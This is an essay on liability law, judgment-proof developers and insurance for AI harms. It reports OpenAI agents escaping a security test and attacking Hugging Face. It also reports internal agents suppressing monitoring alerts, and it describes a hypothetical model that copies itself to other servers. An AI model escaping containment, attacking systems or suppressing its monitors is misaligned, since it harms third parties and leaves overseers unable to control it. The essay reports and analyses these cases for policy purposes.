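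There is some evidence that litigation uncovers danger in this way. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls in which private lawyers' investigations helped start the recall process. But the public learns little if the parties settle in secret, as Character.AI and the families suing it did. The evidence also has to be good. *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes* shows formally that outsiders learn more from a finding of fault than from a finding of strict liability only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is informative enough. Otherwise the inquiry into fault adds noise. Customers would learn something useful from a verdict on whether a company skipped a test that all its competitors run, but a verdict on whether it should have foreseen behaviour that no model had shown before might depend mostly on which expert the jury liked.

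Jacob and Shapira's argument also works best when the company has already written down what it knows. Discovery can expose an embarrassing memo, but the prospect of discovery can stop someone from writing it. Strict liability would not remove that fear. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of bad conduct would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would become more dangerous to the company, because having been careful would no longer be a defense.

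### Which effect should be stronger

The incentive to test should be stronger than the incentive not to when victims would sue whether or not the developer had tested, and the industry knows how to look for the danger. If a user dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, for example, the family has a reason to sue and the chat log is evidence. The developer should expect a suit even if it has done no research, and the jury will want to know why it didn't run a test that its competitors consider routine.

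A company has more reason not to study its product's harms when its own research would be the best evidence of them. In the earlier example, where users of a companion chatbot had 250 breakdowns a year, the patients could win only with a study showing that the chatbot had more than doubled the risk, and the company holds the usage data that researchers would need. If it neither does the study nor shares the data, it may avoid $250 million in damages. Companies also have less reason to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, because it is harder to call a company careless for omitting a test that nobody has invented.

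Liability gives companies less incentive to disclose than to test. A company can use its test records as a defence without publishing them, because it only has to produce them once somebody sues. If it publishes them earlier, people may learn that they have a claim. Liability should therefore encourage a fair amount of testing for familiar dangers but much less voluntary disclosure, especially of incidents that outsiders haven't noticed.

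### The attack on Hugging Face and California's suit

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

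OpenAI then announced the incident on July 21 and published a report in August. On September 16 it issued *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary plan for disclosing cases in which models act against the company's intentions, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally.

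OpenAI was more open than the theory of deliberate ignorance would predict, but it could hardly have kept the main incident secret, since the victim had discovered it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month.

Bonta sued on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

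The count of 80 doesn't show how serious the incidents were, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to consider some too minor to publish. But if the figures are right, the public had heard about only a third of them, and it learned the total because an official with subpoena power had asked. Private plaintiffs generally can't demand documents until they have sued, and people don't sue over incidents they haven't heard of.

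OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had published a detailed technical report and an independent one. The company also said it had notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It wants to work with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

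The suit relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. He also argues that the testing is a public nuisance because it endangers computer systems the public depends on. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and return any money it obtained improperly.

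He also asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalty. So could the surrender of profits, although it would be hard to work out how much profit came from careless tests of models that were not yet on sale.

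Other developers may draw contradictory lessons from the suit. Bonta faults OpenAI for disclosing too little, but he also uses its disclosures against it. Newsday reports that he cites OpenAI's October announcement that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also uses nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that it could foresee this one. A cautious lawyer at a competitor might conclude that publishing such findings is a mistake. The better lesson is probably to disclose problems and fix them promptly, since the main complaint is that OpenAI continued testing despite what it knew. But a developer that finds a problem it can't fix would still have a reason not to disclose it.

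### What Hugging Face could recover

According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but the attack affected no other models, datasets or applications that customers use. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. The statements may be consistent if OpenAI meant that its agents changed nothing, but a customer with confidential data would care that someone had read it. The main harm to Hugging Face was probably the time its staff spent investigating the attack and securing its systems, along with any business it lost.

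Those are financial losses, which negligence law often excludes. Ramakrishnan discusses a very similar hypothetical, in which a model repeatedly gets into someone's database without doing tangible damage, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat. He concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy, citing *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee had sent critical e-mails to thousands of Intel's staff. Intel had spent time trying to block them, but the California Supreme Court held that it had no claim for trespass because the e-mails neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. Hugging Face suffered an actual break-in, so it could more plausibly argue that the attack impaired its systems, particularly if it had to take any of them offline. But this kind of trespass is an intentional tort, and OpenAI did not intend the attack.

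The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, generally if their losses exceed $5,000 in a year. But the act applies to people who gain access intentionally, and it rules out claims for negligent software design. Ramakrishnan suggests courts could extend the wider duty of care he proposes to cover what the act forbids. Until a court accepts that idea, Hugging Face's best hope may be a voluntary payment from OpenAI. The restitution Bonta is asking for may not help much, because OpenAI obtained no money from Hugging Face.

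Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments, but under present tort law it often will. Even a new duty to cover the cost of break-ins would not apply to an agent that escapes and is caught before it harms anyone. In *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, Poggi and Strulovici (2020) study how to make firms investigate dangerous products before launch when penalties depend on whether damage occurs, however risky the product was. If no damage occurs, a developer that skipped its tests owes nothing, just like one that tested thoroughly, and has saved the cost of testing.

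## Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the defendant owns. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages in full. This leaves victims undercompensated and weakens deterrence, because a company can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of harm.

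In the notation used earlier, a company with enough money chooses its care *x* to minimize *x + p(x)h*. If its assets *A* are smaller than the harm *h*, then under strict liability it minimizes *x + p(x)A* instead. Each dollar of care saves the company less, so it spends less on care, and a company with very few assets takes no care at all. A company that can't pay for the harm may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

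The prospect of ruin also slightly encourages care, because victims cannot collect money that a company has already spent on precautions. The company in effect gets those precautions at a discount. Trout notes that this matters little for rare disasters. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the discount is about a cent on the dollar.

### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion disaster

Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The chance of catastrophe is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes. In the table, each regime's price is its total cost.

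| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Society's expected cost | Company's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents another $1.8 billion of expected harm. But it reduces the company's own expected loss by only $45 million, so the company picks the basic regime.

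With the same figures, a company would choose the advanced regime if it had more than $8 billion and the comprehensive one if it had more than $37.5 billion. A company can therefore have enough reason to take the right precautions even if it has far less money than the whole disaster would cost, as long as the precautions are cheap compared with the harm.

Strict liability gives a developer no reason to limit the size of a disaster if even the smaller disaster would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan imagines two ways of releasing a model, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. One would cause $1 trillion of damage and the other $5 trillion. A developer with less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so its expected loss is the same whichever release it chooses. The same problem applies to limiting how many computers an escaped agent could reach, because that also reduces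 the size of a disaster and not its probability.

### What negligence adds

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability in these situations, because a careful company might pay nothing. Suppose the developer in the second example has $800 billion, and the safer release would cut the chance of a jury finding it careless from 90% to 60%. Choosing that release would lower its expected loss from $7.2 billion to $4.8 billion, so it would do so unless the other release earned at least $2.4 billion more.

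Shavell reaches a similar result for precautions that make accidents less likely. Under negligence, a company that takes sufficient care is not liable, so companies need fewer assets to have an incentive to take the efficient level of care than under strict liability.

However, negligence could lead the $5 billion developer to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, although Ramakrishnan says it gives the company a significant incentive to adopt both. If courts accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company would adopt it, because it would pay $50 million and owe nothing, while the basic regime would cost $60 million including liability. But if courts required the comprehensive regime, which is the best one for society, complying would cost $200 million, so the company would ignore the standard and keep the basic regime. In this example, the more demanding standard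 produces less care. A company would need $30 billion before it chose to comply, which is less than the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability but six times what this one has.

Negligence also depends on juries being willing to find that a company was careful enough, even after a $200 billion catastrophe. If executives expect to lose whatever they do, negligence gives them the same incentives as strict liability. They also need to know in advance roughly what a court will accept, and no court has yet decided what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

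The rule on causation also matters. Suppose victims can recover only for catastrophes that the advanced regime would have prevented. A company with the basic regime would then be liable for only half of the catastrophes it causes, so its expected cost would fall to $35 million and it would no longer spend $50 million on the advanced regime. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* finds more generally that when but-for causation is included, negligence is better than strict liability only under some conditions and can be worse.

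### When the company is already failing

In Shavell's model, a company can lose only what it owns today. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. Suppose the owners of the $5 billion developer expect future profits worth $60 billion. A catastrophe would then cost them $65 billion, and they would choose the comprehensive regime even under strict liability.

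Fear of bankruptcy makes owners careful only if an accident is the most likely cause. Evans and Gilpatric find that a company threatened mainly by liability may take more care than is efficient. A company threatened mainly by running out of money takes less care than one would expect from its limited assets alone, because spending on safety makes commercial failure more likely.

A company that can't pay its existing debts has the worst incentives. Suppose a start-up has $20 million in the bank and must repay $30 million next year. A careful launch of its new agent would earn $5 million, which would all go to the lenders. A rushed launch has a 30% chance of earning $60 million, a 60% chance of earning nothing, and a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm. If the rushed launch succeeded, the owners would keep $50 million after repaying the lenders, so it is worth $15 million to them on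 average, while the careful launch is worth nothing. For society, the rushed launch loses $32 million on average. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter the owners, because if the launch caused harm, their shares would be worthless even if nobody sued.

Trout cites studies finding that companies with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries. This fits the theory that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause, but it also fits the simpler explanation that these companies can't afford safety equipment.

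### Defendants with little to take

The camping-stove shop, or its insurer, can probably pay for one burnt flat, but not for a whole block of them. AI start-ups may have less to pay victims with than their valuations suggest. Trout points out that their assets are mostly intangibles, such as algorithms and brands, or the skills of their staff, who in California are free to leave for a competitor. Creditors can't recover much from either once the company has failed. Accident victims are also usually paid after lenders who hold collateral.

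A company can limit the assets available to pay for harm by putting a risky activity into a subsidiary, since shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum legally required insurance. The state's highest court held that a badly injured pedestrian had not alleged enough to reach the owner's other assets. If the $5 billion developer released its model through a subsidiary with $500 million, and courts respected the separation, the subsidiary would not buy even the basic regime, because it would cost $10 million and reduce the subsidiary's expected loss by only $5 million.

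Courts sometimes hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary it has misused. They can also find the parent itself negligent, which may be the greater obstacle for an AI developer that uses a subsidiary to avoid liability. If the parent's own engineers trained and tested the model, a plaintiff can sue the parent for their carelessness without asking the court to disregard the subsidiary's separate legal status.

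Someone who uses an open-weight model to attack a hospital's computers may be both poor and impossible to identify. These are separate problems, because a poor attacker whom the police are sure to catch will still lose everything he has, while a rich one who hides well will probably never pay, even though he could pay in full. Raising damages to offset a low chance of detection does not deter someone who has no money. For these users, the prospect of prison matters far more than tort liability. Their victims can try to sue the developer if they can find out whose model was used.

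### What the largest developers could pay

In 2025, Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He thought most start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors.

That question no longer applies to Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the cash at $131 billion and reports another $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter. The company then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, CBS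 News, 2026), which should leave it with about $200 billion.

The reserves companies set aside for lawsuits are a poor guide to what they could pay. American accounting rules require a reserve only when a loss is probable and the company can estimate it, so reserves cover suits a company expects to lose, not disasters that haven't happened. Actual payments are more informative. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, a class action over pirated books, and made the first payment of $450 million in August 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At the rate of the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations generate that much cash in about three weeks. If a hundred families each won $20 million over chatbot deaths, the total would be $2 billion, about 1% of Anthropic's cash.

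Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no single AI company could pay for a severe enough catastrophe. For comparison, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. On paper, Anthropic could now pay for damage on Katrina's scale. But the pandemic cost about eight times what the company was worth on its first day of trading, when its value briefly passed $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

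Even a company with $200 billion in cash might not be able to pay victims $200 billion, because other creditors could claim part of the money. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and can't cancel 70% of them by value, or about $441 billion. It would still owe that money if a disaster drove its customers away. Suppose victims had claims for $200 billion, the suppliers claimed the full $441 billion, and the two groups shared $200 billion of cash in proportion to their claims. The victims would get about $62 billion, or 31 cents on the dollar. This calculation is pessimistic, since the suppliers could rent the capacity to someone else and the company's technology would still be worth something.

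OpenAI's finances look more fragile. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to audited figures reported in the press and included in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A company that loses money on its operations depends on investors, who might hesitate to put in more if the money would go to accident victims. OpenAI is also closer to the kind of company Evans and Gilpatric worry about, although its owners still have a very valuable business to lose.

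Neither company is close to being judgment-proof for the injuries people are now suing over. Losses would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars before either company became unable to pay, though smaller developers would reach that point with smaller losses.

### Whether the government would step in

A company that expects a government rescue could also be less careful. Trout thinks this requires a disaster big enough to force an emergency response and an industry that the government considers too important to lose. He believes AI could cause such a disaster, and notes that Democratic and Republican administrations have increasingly treated the AI industry as critical to the economy and national security.

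The effect on care depends on whether the government protects the owners when it rescues the company. Suppose the owners who stand to lose $65 billion think there is a 50% chance that the government would save the company and let them keep their $60 billion of future profits. Their expected loss from a catastrophe would fall to $35 billion, and under strict liability they would downgrade from the comprehensive regime to the advanced one. Under negligence, they would still buy the comprehensive regime if courts required it. But a government can also rescue a company at its owners' expense. When the United States rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took nearly 80% of the company, so existing shareholders lost most of their stake. Owners who expect those terms have almost as much reason to be careful as if they expected bankruptcy.

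An important industry can also survive the loss of one company. If an AI developer failed, its customers could switch to another, whereas electricity customers could not easily switch to another grid. A developer also cannot count on the government's favour. AllMind reports that in August 2026 a federal court ruled that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. Trout adds that a disaster could lead to a regulatory backlash instead of a bailout.

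Governments may help a company in less visible ways, such as paying for the emergency response or giving it favourable loans and contracts afterwards. Trout briefly examined the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that such help was quite limited. The companies responsible relied on government emergency services, but the government seems to have got its money back. For now, expected bailouts are probably a smaller problem than the limit bankruptcy puts on a developer's losses.

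### What founders and directors have at stake

The people who run a company may face quite different losses from the company itself. A founder whose fortune is nearly all in one company's shares would lose most of it in a bankruptcy, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies would lose little. Founders are therefore likely to be more cautious about bankruptcy than their shareholders want.

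Trout argues that founders of technology start-ups tend to be overconfident and unusually willing to take risks, and that venture capitalists encourage this because one enormous success pays for many failures. Trout adds that the company that builds the most powerful agents fastest is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That seems right about people who believe they are deciding humanity's future, but it is less convincing about the lawyers and directors around them.

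Anthropic has separated control from financial interest. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of its directors. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters but no right to money. A trustee with no shares has nothing to gain financially from a reckless launch but also loses nothing financially if damages bankrupt the company, so the threat of liability can influence that person only through a sense of duty. The special share could likewise let the founders keep control after selling most of the stock that a disaster would make worthless.

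Victims can sometimes sue executives personally, as Florida has done with Altman. But executives are generally liable only for wrongs they took part in, and companies usually buy insurance for them. Shavell lists criminal penalties as a possible remedy, because prison can deter people when losing their money is not enough of a threat. But prosecutors usually have to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness.

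## Whether insurers can price and police AI risk

Most businesses pay a yearly premium for liability insurance, which covers damages and legal costs. Trout cites an estimate that insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims, so the threat of a lawsuit usually affects a company through its insurer. Insurance can make that threat more immediate, because the premium is due this year even if a verdict is five years away. It can also make the company less careful, because a fully insured company loses little when it hurts someone. Economists call this moral hazard.

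### How a premium can make a company careful

In the earlier banking example, a $2 million monitoring system cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 2%. The table assumes strict liability, a company that can pay for the whole loss, and an insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

| Insurance | Company's expected yearly cost without the system | With the system | Decision |
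|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | Buys |
| Full cover, same premium either way | $5.0 million | $7.0 million | Declines |
| Same premium either way, but the company pays the first $10 million of any loss | $5.0 million | $6.7 million | Declines |
| Full cover, premium falls if the company has the system | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | Buys |

In the third case, the company pays the first $10 million as a deductible. The deductible would have to be about $67 million to make the company buy the system, and the policy would then cover only a third of the loss. Trout mentions two legal scholars who object that a deductible is just an absence of insurance. He replies that even small deductibles can affect behaviour more than one would expect from this arithmetic.

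A premium that rewards care works much better, but the insurer has to know whether the company has the safety system and whether the system works. The insurer can send auditors, make the system a condition of cover, and refuse to pay a claim if the company broke the policy's terms.

Insurance can even correct for slow courts. In the earlier example, a company that discounted the future at 10% a year declined to install the system when damages were five years away. An insurer that earns 4% a year on its reserves would still cut the company's premium by about $2.5 million for installing it, which is enough to cover the system's cost.

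Insurers can price and police AI risk only if courts make someone pay for the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, makes this point against the idea that insurance could replace liability. If negligence law doesn't cover the money that the banking agent loses, the company has little liability to insure, and its premium will not reflect that harm.

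### Trout's test for when insurance reduces harm

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and provides AI cover. He finished his research before joining and says AIUC did not fund it, but his conclusion that insurers could do a lot for AI safety suits his employer. He is frank, though, about how often insurers have failed.

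The first step in his framework is to ask how far a company's incentives are from what they should be before it buys insurance. If liability already worked perfectly, insurance could not improve the company's level of care, and moral hazard could make it worse. Insurers can improve care only where something else distorts the company's incentives, such as having too few assets to pay damages.

Trout sees the most room for improvement in accidents that cause more than $100 million of harm to people who are not customers. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Customers put little pressure on a company to prevent such accidents, and people tend to neglect dangers they have never seen. He sees much less room for improvement when a user follows bad advice and suffers a minor loss.

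He finds that, besides racing for market share, the leading AI developers underinvest in safety research that competitors can copy, and that each would suffer if another's accident ruined the whole industry's reputation. An insurer that covers all of them has no stake in who wins the race and benefits if they all use the same safety research.

Insurers must also be willing to put effort into preventing losses. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, while small businesses mostly get standard terms. The camping-stove shop can therefore expect to fill in a form rather than have an engineer test its bot. Trout also finds that insurers do more to prevent losses if they specialise in one industry or are mutuals, which their policyholders own. Competition can discourage the effort, because once an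 insurer has made a customer safer, a rival may offer that customer a lower premium.

The evidence fits this pattern but is fairly limited. Trout cites studies in which insurance against minor pollution did little good or made pollution worse, while insurance against major spills and leaking tanks seems to have helped. In an American study of car insurance, drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. But these drivers had chosen to be monitored, and Trout says few studies can isolate the effect of insurance itself.

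An insurer also gains from reducing liability, even when harm stays the same. It can hire engineers to prevent accidents or lawyers to make them harder to prove, and it will prefer whichever costs less. Trout therefore wants strict liability, which leaves less to dispute. This conflicts with Ramakrishnan's case for negligence, and Trout's argument is strongest for insured companies, because their insurers will make that cost comparison. However, strict liability would not stop an insurer from hiding evidence of causation.

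### Exclusions, and policies that do not mention AI

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. A commercial general liability policy covers injuries and property damage that a business causes, so it would probably have paid for the stove fire, because nothing in it said otherwise. Insurance lawyers call this arrangement "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*

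The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American insurers use for these policies. Since January 2026 it has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of three forms. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so a shop with this form would still have cover for the fire. CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

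The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that may cover even a very loose connection. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job, even if people did all the other work.

Rosanes also reports the best available figures on uptake. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, reviewed filings in 49 states and the District of Columbia through July 2026. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force.

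The 2,369 records are filings with state regulators, not policies. An insurer that files the same form in forty states presumably adds forty records, and a filing in force allows the insurer to use the exclusion but doesn't show how often it does. The later article *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the same records, but its headline treats them as policies. The true number of policies with the exclusion could be far higher or lower. The article's list of insurers is more informative. By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents.

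CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon, but says nobody may know how widely they are used until businesses renew their policies.

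*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI. A business with such a policy has a reasonable chance of being paid, because courts, Trout notes, tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, but it may have to sue its insurer first.

Marsh, a large insurance broker, opposes broad exclusions. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer said it would often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Suppose an employee of the stove shop drafts a safety leaflet with a chatbot and rewrites half of it, and a customer misreads it and gets burned. It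 is hard to say whether the burn arose out of generative AI. Marsh earns its living by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad, but the objection seems right.

The think tank CSIS says insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal" and argues that, for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a hospital whose lenders and customers demand proof of cover, but it is less plausible for a small shop. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns brokers that most of their clients haven't checked whether their policies cover AI.

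An AI exclusion in a liability policy should make a business more careful, because it must bear the loss itself. But a shop that hasn't read the exclusion will take no extra care, and no insurer will have a reason to inspect its bot. If the bot causes a fire that does $60,000 of damage to a neighbour's property and the shop has only $20,000, the neighbour loses $40,000 that a policy that didn't mention AI might have paid.

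### Specialist policies, and what the largest developers can buy

When insurers began excluding hacking from general policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that no state-licensed and supervised ("admitted") insurer yet offers a policy that fills the gap for generative AI. Businesses have to turn to specialists, many of which work through the less regulated surplus market. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) names Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch as competitors of AIUC.

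Specialists can attach conditions to coverage, as Armilla does in a policy that insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing in 2025. Armilla first assesses how well a customer's AI tool works, and the policy pays if the tool causes a loss after its performance falls below that level. This gives customers a reason to have tools tested before using them. But the policy covers deterioration more than ordinary mistakes, so losses caused by a chatbot that had always explained a stove's gas valves badly might not be covered.

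The largest developers hold insurance for professional errors, general liability and cyber incidents, according to Trout. Large companies often build up this coverage in layers of $5 million to $15 million from different insurers. Trout is almost certain that these policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, so if one faulty answer led to 50 lawsuits, a $5 million limit might have to cover them all.

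The insurance available to AI developers is small compared with what they might owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. If a hundred families each won $20 million, even $300 million would cover only 15% of the $2 billion owed. Trout wrote in January 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could buy enough cover.

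According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity. The company also discloses that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that some of its promises to cover other parties' losses have no upper limit.

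A developer with little insurance pays for most of the harm it causes, which limits moral hazard. But it also leaves no insurer with enough money at stake to spend months examining a frontier model. Insurance therefore probably does little to change the incentives that liability already gives the leading developers.

### What makes AI hard to insure

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there are few for AI. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that merely use AI barely appear in it. An insurer could learn something from the study about the risk of a copyright suit against a developer, but almost nothing about the risks of a business that uses AI, such as a stove shop.

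The models also change within months, while a business policy typically lasts a year. A shop's supplier may replace the model behind its bot halfway through the policy, and the old model's claims history may not be much use in predicting the new one's claims. Trout thinks critics exaggerate the shortage of data, because an insurer can test a live AI system cheaply by trying to make it fail, but he accepts that rapid change is a difficulty. Insurers could retest whenever the model changes, but that would probably cost too much for a policy that brings in a few hundred dollars a year.

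A harder problem is that one model may serve thousands of policyholders. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $60,000 claim over its bot. In the middle column below, the bots fail independently. In the last column, every shop uses the same model, and a single fault makes all the bots fail together.

| | Bots fail separately | All bots fail together |
|---|---|---|
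| Average claims per year | $6 million | $6 million |
| Claims in an ordinary year | $4 million to $8 million | Nothing |
| Claims in the worst year of a hundred | About $7.4 million | $600 million |
| Premium per shop | About $610 | About $3,600 |

The premiums are based on an insurer that keeps enough capital to pay claims in the worst year and whose investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that capital at risk. The insurer needs no more than $2 million beyond the premiums if the bots fail separately, but roughly $600 million if they fail together. The extra return on $600 million costs five times as much as the expected claims. Few shops would pay a premium that high, and an insurer that charged $610 would go bankrupt in a year when the bots failed together.

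Real portfolios fall between these extremes, since shops use different models and add different instructions. An insurer can also limit how many customers using the same model it covers, or pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. Reinsurance helps less if the reinsurers already cover other businesses that use that model.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance had similar problems, and insurers have had more than twenty years to work on them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security and that insurers will probably do no better with AI.

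Companies kept most cyberattacks secret, partly because they feared lawsuits, so insurers did not know how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might cover whether a company used encryption but often not whether it had set it up properly. A more thorough inspection might have annoyed customers and sent them to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. This is the second case in the banking table, in which the company declines the monitoring system.

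Insurers learned less than they should have, even from their own claims. Schwarcz and Wolff say the lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might later use the record. This fear of creating evidence, which can also make AI developers reluctant to test their models, kept insurers from learning which precautions worked.

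Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may manage the risk of self-driving car crashes well, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. But they expect insurers will mostly help the makers of chatbots and agents limit their liability, perhaps through lawyers and symbolic safeguards. They would rather have governments require companies to report incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

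Other accounts of cyber insurance are more favorable. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, a standard precaution. Trout adds that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require multi-factor authentication, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best.

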